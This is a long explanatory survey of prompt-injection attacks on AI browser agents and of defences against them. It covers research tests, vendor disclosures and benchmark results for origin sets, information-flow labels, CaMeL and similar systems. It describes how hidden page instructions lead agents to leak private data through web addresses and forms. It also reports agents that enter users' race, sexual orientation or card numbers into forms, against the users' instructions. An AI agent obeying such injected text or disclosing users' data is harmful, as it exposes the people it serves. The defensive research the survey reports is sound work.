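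Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in or added AI assistants in early 2026. ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet all read frames from other sites when summarising a page. The researchers demonstrated a complete theft of data between sites only in Atlas. The other three assistants did not follow their simple prompt injections, but the researchers had not tried to write sophisticated ones. Firefox's AI Mode received only the text of the main page, after the user pressed a button, and could not act on websites.

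Wang and colleagues measured how often agents carry private data between sites. They imitated ten kinds of private page, such as bank accounts and mailboxes, and five kinds of site where a stranger might read what the agent writes. In each run, the agent did an ordinary task on a private page and then another on one of these sites, which contained an injection. ChatGPT Atlas copied the private data in 99 of 150 runs. In the open-source browser BrowserOS, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rate was 3–42% on imitation Reddit pages, depending on the private page, and 81–100% on imitation Google Forms. Perhaps a request for personal details looks more normal on a form.

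Those figures count only exact copies, so they miss any data the agent reworded. They also describe deliberate attacks. When Wang and colleagues removed the injections, the agents copied nothing from one page to the next.

### Separate storage for each site

Browsers also separate sites to make tracking harder. Suppose the recipe page and a news page both load a picture from `images.example.net`. If the browser has one cookie store for that host, the host can set an identifier on the first page and read it on the second, which shows that the same person visited both.

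Storage partitioning prevents this by giving the host a separate store for each site that embeds it. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) also describes network-state partitioning, which separates image caches and similar data by site. Without it, a tracker could notice that a picture loads unusually fast and infer that the browser had already loaded it on another site.

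Partitioning doesn't stop the request, so the host still receives any private data in the address. It also doesn't affect an agent's memory, which may contain text from every site the agent has read.

Developers could partition that memory too. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest isolating agents by origin, so that an agent hit by an injection on the recipe site would have no access to the user's emails. But that agent also could not use the recipe to buy ingredients from the grocery shop. People use these agents largely to combine information from several sites, so a practical design needs some permitted way to pass data between sites.

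### Google's two sets of sites

Google launched auto browse, the agent in Chrome, in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) gives shopping and comparing hotel prices as examples of its use. A month earlier, Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, had explained how Google planned to limit it. For each session, Chrome keeps two sets of origins:

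- On read-only origins, the agent may read pages.
- On read-writable origins, it may also click and type.

The planner, the model that reads pages and chooses the next step, can propose a new origin but can't add it. A separate gating function checks whether the origin is relevant to the user's task. This function receives no web content, so text on a page can't influence it directly. The planner can also use a page as context if the user shares it with the agent.

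Chrome also uses a model to vet each new origin before the agent goes there, including when a page moves to another origin by itself. Ordinary software refuses any address the planner writes unless it is a known public address, much as OpenAI's address check does.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before Chrome carries it out. It has less information than the planner because it receives a description of the action but not the web page. It only has to approve or reject the action, and it vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the planner tries another plan, or returns control to the user if it keeps failing. The critic may miss a harmful action that looks like a normal part of the task.

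Finally, the agent asks the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. According to Parker, the agent will also "try to pause" before purchases, messages and other important actions. It checks for sensitive sites against a fixed list, but it relies partly on a model to recognise important actions, and this may sometimes fail. Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is stricter and can't open some sensitive sites even with the user's approval.

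The gating function is the most important part of this design and the hardest to judge from outside. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Google determines relevance, or how well the decision withstands malicious input. The planner reads untrusted pages and may propose an attacker's site because one of them contains instructions to do so. If the site has a plausible name and seems to sell the right product, the gating function might accept it.

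Google's first version was also simpler than the full design, tracking only the read-writable set. This may be why Chrome with Gemini still read frames from other sites in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again described an agent limited to origins relevant to its task, but did not mention separate sets for reading and writing.

### One grocery order

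Suppose a user asks Chrome's agent to add the soup ingredients to a basket at their usual grocery shop, `https://shop.example.org`, and buy them. A stranger has posted a prompt injection in the recipe page's comments. The table shows how the full design should handle the order.

| Event | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the recipe | Gating function | The recipe site joins the read-only set |
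| The recipe page shows an advertisement in a frame from another site | Read-only set | The user sees the advertisement, but the model does not |
| The recipe page loads its picture from `images.example.net` | None | The browser requests the picture as usual |
| The agent opens the shop and fills the basket | Gating function, then the critic for each action | The shop joins the read-writable set |
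| The injection tells the agent to read the user's webmail | Gating function | Chrome should refuse, because the order doesn't require email |
| The injection tells the agent to post the user's delivery address as a comment | Read-writable set | Chrome refuses, because the agent may only read the recipe site |
| The injection tells the agent to put the delivery address in a web address and open it | Check for known public addresses | Chrome refuses |
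| The agent reaches the payment page | User confirmation | The user approves or completes the purchase |

The sets therefore stop the most direct ways of stealing the user's email or delivery address, but they don't limit what a permitted page loads. Once Chrome opens the recipe, the page can request images, fonts and scripts from any host its own policy allows, just as it would for a human visitor. The recipe's author wrote the image's URL before the agent visited, so the request for that image contains nothing from the user's mailbox.

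Pages are riskier when the agent types on them. For example, a shop's scripts can send the agent's search terms to an analytics company. If the agent writes a message on a site that displays outside images, the site controls whether they load. To prevent such leaks, Chrome would need a separate limit on the page's own requests, and a strict limit would break many shopping sites. A tracker blocklist would stop some known analytics services with less disruption.

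Another problem is that one origin may host pages from people who don't trust each other. Google Docs and Google Forms share a host, so permission to edit a document there could also cover a form whose answers go to a stranger. The critic might detect that filling in a form is not part of the task, but the origin sets would not stop the agent from doing so.

### Passing data between permitted sites

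Chrome's design lets the agent pass data from any site it may read to any site it may write to. The grocery order depends on this, but the shop may learn more than the user intended.

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reveal a private fact without any prompt injection. In one task, the agent read on a trade union's website that its user was a member. It then had to register the user for a community event, either through the union or without naming an organisation. The user had told it not to share personal details with any website, but agents that had read about the membership chose the union in 90.3% of sessions, and the event's website could record the choice.

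Across all 20 scenarios, agents with a private fact in their context revealed it in 61.1% of sessions. The researchers also ran agents that had not read the fact, to check whether agents preferred certain options anyway. Everyday browsing probably leaks such facts less often, because each test page offered an option that matched the secret, and ordinary websites often don't. Limiting which sites the agent may read and write to wouldn't help here, because the agent was supposed to use both websites and did nothing that looked like an attack.

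Wang and colleagues propose a stricter control, SOPGuard. It labels everything the agent reads with the origin of that content and carries the labels over to any text the agent derives from it, so a reworded email keeps the mailbox's label. Before the agent writes labelled text to a different origin, SOPGuard prompts the user. It reduced violations in their tests to zero and made the browser 2.07–5.79% slower, with no statistically significant loss in the agent's task performance.

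That zero partly follows from the definition, since Wang and colleagues don't count transfers the user has approved. For the grocery order, SOPGuard might ask about every ingredient, and a user who has approved ten may approve the delivery address too. SOPGuard would work better if the user could approve a route once, such as from the recipe site to the shop, and was then asked only about data from elsewhere.

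### Audits of browser agents

Ukani and colleagues tested eight products in late 2025: ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner, Perplexity's Comet, Amazon's Nova Act, Browserbase's Director, Browser Use, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and Claude for Chrome. They took 15 measurements, using documentation, source code, existing browser test sites and their own pages. They counted only problems that users would not have had if they had used the agent's underlying browser themselves, and they compared Chromium-based agents with an ordinary copy of Chrome.

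They found 30 problems, including at least two in every product and seven in Director. Seven of the 30 were that a product runs its model on a company's servers, which most users probably already expect.

To test tracker blocking, Ukani and colleagues sent each agent to a page that tries to load advertisements, analytics tools and error-monitoring tools. Only Comet, which uses Brave's blocking software, blocked more than its underlying browser. It stopped all the analytics and error-monitoring files, as well as two additional banner advertisements. The other agents gave about as much protection as Chrome without a blocking extension. The researchers counted no problems in this test, but only because they compared the agents with Chrome, which has no built-in tracker blocklist.

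Nova Act and Browser Use partitioned less storage than Chrome does. Project Mariner partitioned third-party cookies by default, which Chrome does not. Comet and Browser Use removed some tracking parameters from addresses. None of the eight agents sent the Global Privacy Control signal, which asks sites not to sell the user's data.

The most worrying result for data theft came from an imitation shoe shop. Ukani and colleagues gave the agents details about a fictional user and asked them to find the cheapest shoes. One page offered a discount in return for personal details, and another hid the price until the visitor entered them. Claude Computer Use and Director entered details from an earlier conversation on both pages, including the user's login, race and sexual orientation. Director also entered a credit card number. Claude for Chrome entered an age and a postal code, but only on the page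 that hid the price. Both pages collected the information through a form and contained no injection.

Vendors responded differently to the reports. Six products had failed to warn about a known phishing page. Perplexity fixed this in Comet, Amazon paid a bounty for the report about Nova Act, and Google gave the problem its second-highest priority. OpenAI dismissed the report about ChatGPT Agent, and Director's makers dismissed all four reports they received. Anthropic asked for more information about the leaks of personal details.

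Some AI browser extensions also share data directly with tracking companies. BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You* describes another audit, in which the assistants Sider and TinaMind sent users' prompts and network addresses to Google Analytics. A limit on where the agent may type would not prevent this, because the extension itself sends the data.

### Disclosures in 2026

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes browser agents that leaked data between sites and recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. It doesn't name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure.

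According to the University of Washington, Roesner and Kohlbrenner had good exchanges about their findings with Google, Microsoft and Brave, but OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. OpenAI's reason was that the researchers had no complete prompt injection attack. That is a reasonable way to decide which bugs to fix first, but a poor reason to let the separation between sites depend on the model, because a better injection may appear at any time.

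In July, Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome that other browser extensions could exploit without a malicious page. In May, Anthropic had restricted other extensions to asking Claude for a fixed set of tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an extension with access to claude.ai could still start those tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. By default the user has to approve each task, but *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) notes that in "Act without asking" mode Claude reads the data silently.

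Anthropic acknowledged the reports within a day and later closed them as resolved, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, but Manifold said the flaw remained in the current release. Anthropic had limited the tasks but had not reliably checked who requested them. Origin sets would not have stopped this, because a request to read Gmail makes Gmail relevant to the task.

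In August, Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on Claude in Chrome and the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Atlas. For an attack to work, the user only had to visit a page with hidden instructions. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that some vendors declined to release a fix.

Meanwhile, companies have given these agents more access. *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) reports that since July, Google's agent Gemini Spark has been able to use the accounts its user is signed in to, if the user permits it. Sensitive actions still need approval.

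### Signed-out browsing and Lockdown Mode

Users can also leave the agent signed out of their accounts. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, the agent mode in ChatGPT Atlas received personalised pages only after the user switched it to "logged in". A signed-out agent can still compare prices or read reviews, and an injection can't make it open the user's mailbox.

The setting persists, however, so someone who logs the agent in for one purchase may forget to log it out before the next task. Returning to signed-out browsing after each task would be safer. Signing out also doesn't remove information the agent already has from the conversation. In the shoe shop test, Claude Computer Use and Director leaked details from an earlier chat, not from a logged-in account.

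OpenAI's Lockdown Mode mainly limits the ways data can leave ChatGPT. It restricts browsing to stored pages, turns off agent mode, and may prevent ChatGPT from showing images in ordinary answers, which blocks leaks through markdown images. Users also can't approve network access for programs in Canvas, so a prompt injection can't lead them to do so. OpenAI extended the mode from organisations to personal accounts in June 2026.

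Lockdown Mode doesn't turn off ChatGPT's memory or file uploads, so the model can still read private data along with malicious instructions. On personal accounts, it blocks live connections to other services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In company workspaces, OpenAI rates sources that ChatGPT searches through an existing index as a medium risk and advises caution. These sources can avoid some live requests, as stored web pages do, but can still expose sensitive information. Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it more practical to leave on the rest of the time.

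Neither signed-out browsing nor Lockdown Mode suits the grocery order, because the agent needs both the user's account and a live connection to the shop. For such tasks, the agent should have access to as few sites as possible, and the user should check the basket and the delivery details before paying.

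## Experiments on defences in the prompt, the output and the network

Companies seldom publish how often their defences against data theft fail, so most available figures come from tests on agents that researchers built or configured themselves. In these tests, warnings in the prompt stop only some attacks, and checks on the agent's visible answer miss nearly all leaks through web requests. Limits that software enforces outside the model work much better, but some also keep the agent from finishing its tasks.

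### An agent that leaked while summarising a page

For *Silent Egress*, published in February 2026, Lan and colleagues at eBay built an agent that automatically fetches any page its user mentions and gives the page's text to the model. They ran it on their own computers with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. In every run, the user asked only for a summary of a page, which contained a prompt injection designed to make the agent send private data to a server the researchers controlled.

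The researchers placed the injection in four parts of the page, such as the title or the body, and had the agent reach the page directly or through redirects. The agent sent a request to the collecting server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages, so the injections caused the requests.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary looked normal and contained no private data. A company that tests its product only by reading the answers would therefore miss almost all of these leaks.

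The 88% counts every request to the server, some of which may have contained no private data. When the injection asked for everything in one request, private data arrived in the first request in 97% of runs. Inspecting requests one at a time can miss a leak that an agent spreads over several.

### Results for each defence

Lan and colleagues then tested eight defences, with 30 runs for each and 30 more without any defence. The injection was always in the page's body.

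| Defence | How it works | Agent tried to leak | Data request got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100% |
| Warning | The system prompt tells the model never to follow instructions from web pages | 67% | 67% |
| Markers | Tags around the page's text label it as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | Both of the above | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist | Software permits only four named hosts | 100% | 0% |
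| "Redirect detection" | Software refuses suspicious address patterns | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | Software refuses addresses with words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Randomness filter | Software refuses addresses with random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| Everything together | | 0% | 0% |

The warning helped somewhat, but the model still followed the page's instructions in 20 of 30 runs. With markers added, it did so in 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

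The allowlist had the clearest result. The agent tried to leak data every time, and the software blocked every attempt without having to recognise the attack. But the test doesn't cover leaks through a permitted host, which researchers have found in shipped assistants.

"Redirect detection" is a misleading name, because this defence is a blocklist of address patterns. Lan and colleagues tested it only on pages that the agent reached without a redirect, so the result doesn't show that it would catch a redirect.

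The results for the two filters are hard to explain. A filter that examines an address after the model has written it shouldn't affect whether the model attempts a leak, unless information about the filter reaches the model. But attempts fell to 23% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the data, and that it avoided random-looking values when the software checked for them. They don't explain how the model would have received information about the check. Reformatted data should also have passed the keyword filter and reached the server, but the paper reports no such leaks. These zeros are therefore weak evidence that filtering addresses by content works.

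Lan and colleagues made the attack easier by putting the secrets directly into the conversation, so the agent didn't have to look for them, and by using a system prompt that explained little beyond how to call tools. But their injections were simple, so they call their success rates a lower bound. Because the experiment could overstate or understate the risk, 88% isn't a useful estimate for any real product. The difference between the warning and the allowlist is more likely to hold elsewhere, because only the warning depends on the model's cooperation.

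### Larger models are not always easier to attack

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, gives little support to Lan and colleagues' expectation that more capable models would be at least as vulnerable. Lan and colleagues had expected this because such models use tools more reliably and follow instructions better. Rall, Bauer and colleagues tested 28 models without added defences. Each model could open web pages and search a fictional company's documents, which contained a secret about a project. The user asked for a summary of a web page with hidden instructions to send out the secret.

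The researchers made 1,068 attempts on each model. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of them, Qwen3 235B in 28.3% and Llama 4 Maverick in 10.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b never leaked it. Model size made no clear difference. DeepSeek V3.1, with 685 billion parameters, leaked in 1.9% of attempts, while Qwen3 32B leaked in 8.2%. Rall and colleagues think the developer's training matters more, and point out that OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions from the developer and user above text that a tool returns.

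Attack success also depends on the task, so a single success rate for a model means little without a description of what the agent was doing. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B, the same small model as in *Silent Egress*, on part of AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software and a fixed set of attacks. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 58% of the chat tests, 19% of the banking tests and none of the office tests. In one office test, the model read the injection in a calendar entry, ignored it and correctly answered the user's question about appointments.

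### Ten defences on longer tasks

Most AgentDojo tasks are short, and an agent can fully plan all but six of them before it starts. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a harder benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, programming and daily life, which take about seven steps on average. The agent has to change its plan along the way, for example when a shop emails it a one-time code. It also has to follow some outside instructions, such as a request to log in before paying, so a defence that ignores all of them fails.

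The table gives results for two of the models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counts as successful if the agent does what the attacker wanted, which may be something other than leaking data. The share of completed tasks comes from runs without an attack.

| Defence | How it works | GPT-4o: attacks succeed | GPT-4o: tasks completed | Gemini: attacks succeed | Gemini: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
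| None | | 37.8% | 53.3% | 20.6% | 51.7% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 31.2% | 63.3% | 23.9% | 51.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 27.6% | 55.0% | 16.9% | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Discards tool results that look like injections | 27.2% | 60.0% | 14.5% | 58.3% |
| PIGuard | Same | 1.7% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 11.7% |
| ProtectAI | Same | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
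| Tool Filter | Removes tools that the task doesn't seem to need | 4.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules that a model writes and updates | 1.7% | 6.7% | 1.6% | 25.0% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan and checks any departure from it | 0.8% | 30.0% | 1.1% | 36.7% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program and tracks its data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With only 60 tasks, a difference of a few percentage points in the completion columns amounts to one or two tasks, but the larger differences are clear. Defences in the prompt let the agent keep working but stop few attacks. PIGuard and ProtectAI stop nearly all attacks but also discard the harmless instructions that the agent needs.

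PromptGuard 2 seems to have no drawbacks until somebody attacks. GPT-4o's completion rate then falls from 60% to 21%, because the filter discards the whole tool result, including the information the user asked for. An attacker who can't steal anything could still use the filter to stop the agent from working.

Of these defences, DRIFT perhaps best balances security with task completion, but GPT-4o completed only slightly more than half as many tasks with it as without it. The tenth defence, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. It completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 10% for ordinary Llama 3.3, and 9% of the attacks on it succeeded, compared with 12%.

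Newer models resist these attacks much better. In Li and colleagues' tests, between 0.4% and 5.6% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 without any defence. The researchers suspect that developers have trained such models on the best-known attacks, so unfamiliar attacks may succeed more often.

A low attack success rate per attempt also protects less when an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

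### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look better than it is. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) let the attacker revise an injection after seeing whether it worked. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the revised attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on this agent, only Progent also stopped nearly all the revised ones.

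Progent also did well in a smaller test by Narisetty and colleagues. It cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5 7B from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an injection written to get past Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. However, the researchers tried just one such injection, on a weak model, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools of this kind. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

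These results favour rules that software checks outside the model. Progent's rules cover which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, but not where those arguments came from. If the agent is allowed to send email, for example, a rule about the email tool may not distinguish the user's own words from a paragraph copied from a confidential file.

### Labels for private and untrusted data

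SOPGuard labels what a browser agent reads with its origin. This is a form of information-flow control, an old computer security technique for tracking where data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, which applies the technique to every tool an agent uses.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One lists the people who may read it, and the other marks it as untrusted if an outsider could have written it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result keeps the restrictions of both. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read an email, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a file, then only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. If either source is untrusted, so is the summary.

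Before a tool call, ordinary software can check two rules:

1. The agent may take an important action only if untrusted text had no influence on it.
2. The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. If *R* is the set of people who can read the channel and *S* is the set of permitted readers, then *R* ⊆ *S* must hold.

Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent put a sentence from one of the user's emails into the address of the soup picture. The owner of `images.example.net` could read that address but isn't a permitted reader of the email, so the second rule blocks the request. As with SOPGuard, rewording or translating the sentence doesn't remove its label.

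The drawback is that labels spread quickly. Once the model has read one email from a stranger, everything it writes afterwards counts as private and untrusted, and it can do very little. FIDES therefore hides such data from the model. If the user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, it works like this:

1. The mail tool returns the emails. FIDES stores them and gives the main model only a name for each stored item.
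2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the stored emails. FIDES stores the summary and labels it too.
3. The main model writes a call to the message tool, with the colleague's name from the user's request and the name of the stored summary.
4. The software checks the labels, inserts the summary and sends the message.

An injection in one of the emails can spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient, because the injection never reaches the main model. The policy for this tool has to allow untrusted text in the message while requiring a trusted recipient. A company that wants more protection can also forbid untrusted text in the message.

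Sometimes the main model needs a fact from the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so the email's sender has at most one bit of influence over the agent's next step.

The labels don't cover everything an outsider could infer. If the agent calls one public tool when a secret is true and another when it is false, anyone who can see the calls learns the secret, even though the agent sent no private text. An agent that chooses among permitted web addresses has the same weakness. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything private.

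### What FIDES and CaMeL cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks, and none succeeded once the checks were added. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack. The last column is a simple average of the other four.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average |
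|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

Hiding untrusted data recovered some of the tasks that the checks alone had blocked, but the agent still completed far fewer than without protection, partly because GPT-4o often confused the names of stored items. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

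A better model can't fix the remaining failures. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. An outsider could have written the file, so the policy blocks the payment as designed, and the user's bill goes unpaid.

The perfect security score also depends on labels that were unusually easy to assign. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if AgentDojo contained an attack that used it. A company has no such list of attacks and must decide which fields a stranger could write to. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so one forgotten label could make the system vulnerable again. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more tasks.

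Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) separates instructions from data more strictly. A model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside text. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags before each tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracking methods, says CaMeL isolates "control flow from data flow". A web page can therefore supply a value to the program but can't add a step to it.

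CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text. Narisetty and colleagues report these figures and add that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways to leak information indirectly. The completion rates aren't comparable with those for FIDES because the tests used different models.

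CaMeL lost seven points on AgentDojo and failed completely on AgentDyn for the same reason. It writes its program in advance, which suits tasks that the agent can plan in advance, and these make up almost all of AgentDojo but none of AgentDyn. The AgentDyn test was also somewhat unfair, because Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, and CaMeL relies on the user to approve actions that its policy would otherwise block. CaMeL also needs extensive policies for each set of tasks, which is why Ma and colleagues left it out of their tests on AgentDyn. It would probably do better with good policies and a user available to approve actions, but a company would have to provide both.

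*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a newer system that tries to keep more of the agent's usefulness. FlowSeal labels private records with their owners and checks every call that writes or shares something. When the labels don't show whether a text reveals a record, a separate model checks, seeing only the record and the text. In one test, this reduced leaks from 52.2% to 0.5%. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best alternative. But these tests involved other people asking the agent for information and deliberately left out prompt injection, so they don't show that FlowSeal would stop a malicious web page.

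*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, finds that label tracking is often too slow for agents that must respond quickly, and that many systems prompt the user when an action breaks a rule. It calls for principled ways to relax labels when it is safe to do so.

### Why browsers never adopted labels

Researchers tried similar labels in browsers long before language models could use tools. JSFlow, a JavaScript interpreter, labels every value a script handles, so it can stop a script that has read a password from sending it to another site. COWL labels whole pages and frames. A frame that has read another site's private data can keep working, but the browser then limits where it may send anything.

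No major browser adopted either system, probably for practical reasons. Labelling every value slows down scripts that do millions of small operations. Many websites also load analytics and advertising scripts whose purpose is to send data elsewhere, so strict labels would have broken those sites until their developers wrote exceptions. They had little reason to do so, because the same-origin policy already kept other sites' scripts from reading their pages.

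Labels are more attractive for agents. An agent calls only a few tools per task, and checking a label takes almost no time compared with running the model. SOPGuard slowed its browser only slightly, and CaMeL's much larger overhead is in the text its models read and write. The company that builds the agent also controls the software that calls the tools, so it can label emails and web pages without help from websites. Labels are also more useful in agents because nothing like the same-origin policy separates a stranger's web page from the user's mail once both are in the conversation.

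In another respect, agents are harder to label than scripts. JSFlow can follow a value through each line of a program, but no one can reliably trace how a piece of text affects a language model's output. The software therefore has to treat everything the model writes as dependent on everything it has read, which is why FIDES uses elaborate measures to keep text away from the main model. Costa and colleagues mention research on identifying which messages actually influenced an answer, but a mistake in identifying them would remove a label that the data still needed.

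People also want agents to act on what strangers write, such as meeting requests and bills. If an agent has a narrow job, such as paying invoices from known suppliers, a developer can write a rule once that permits only those payments. But a general assistant receives new kinds of request every day, so its developers would have to keep adding exceptions, much as website owners would have had to do for JSFlow.
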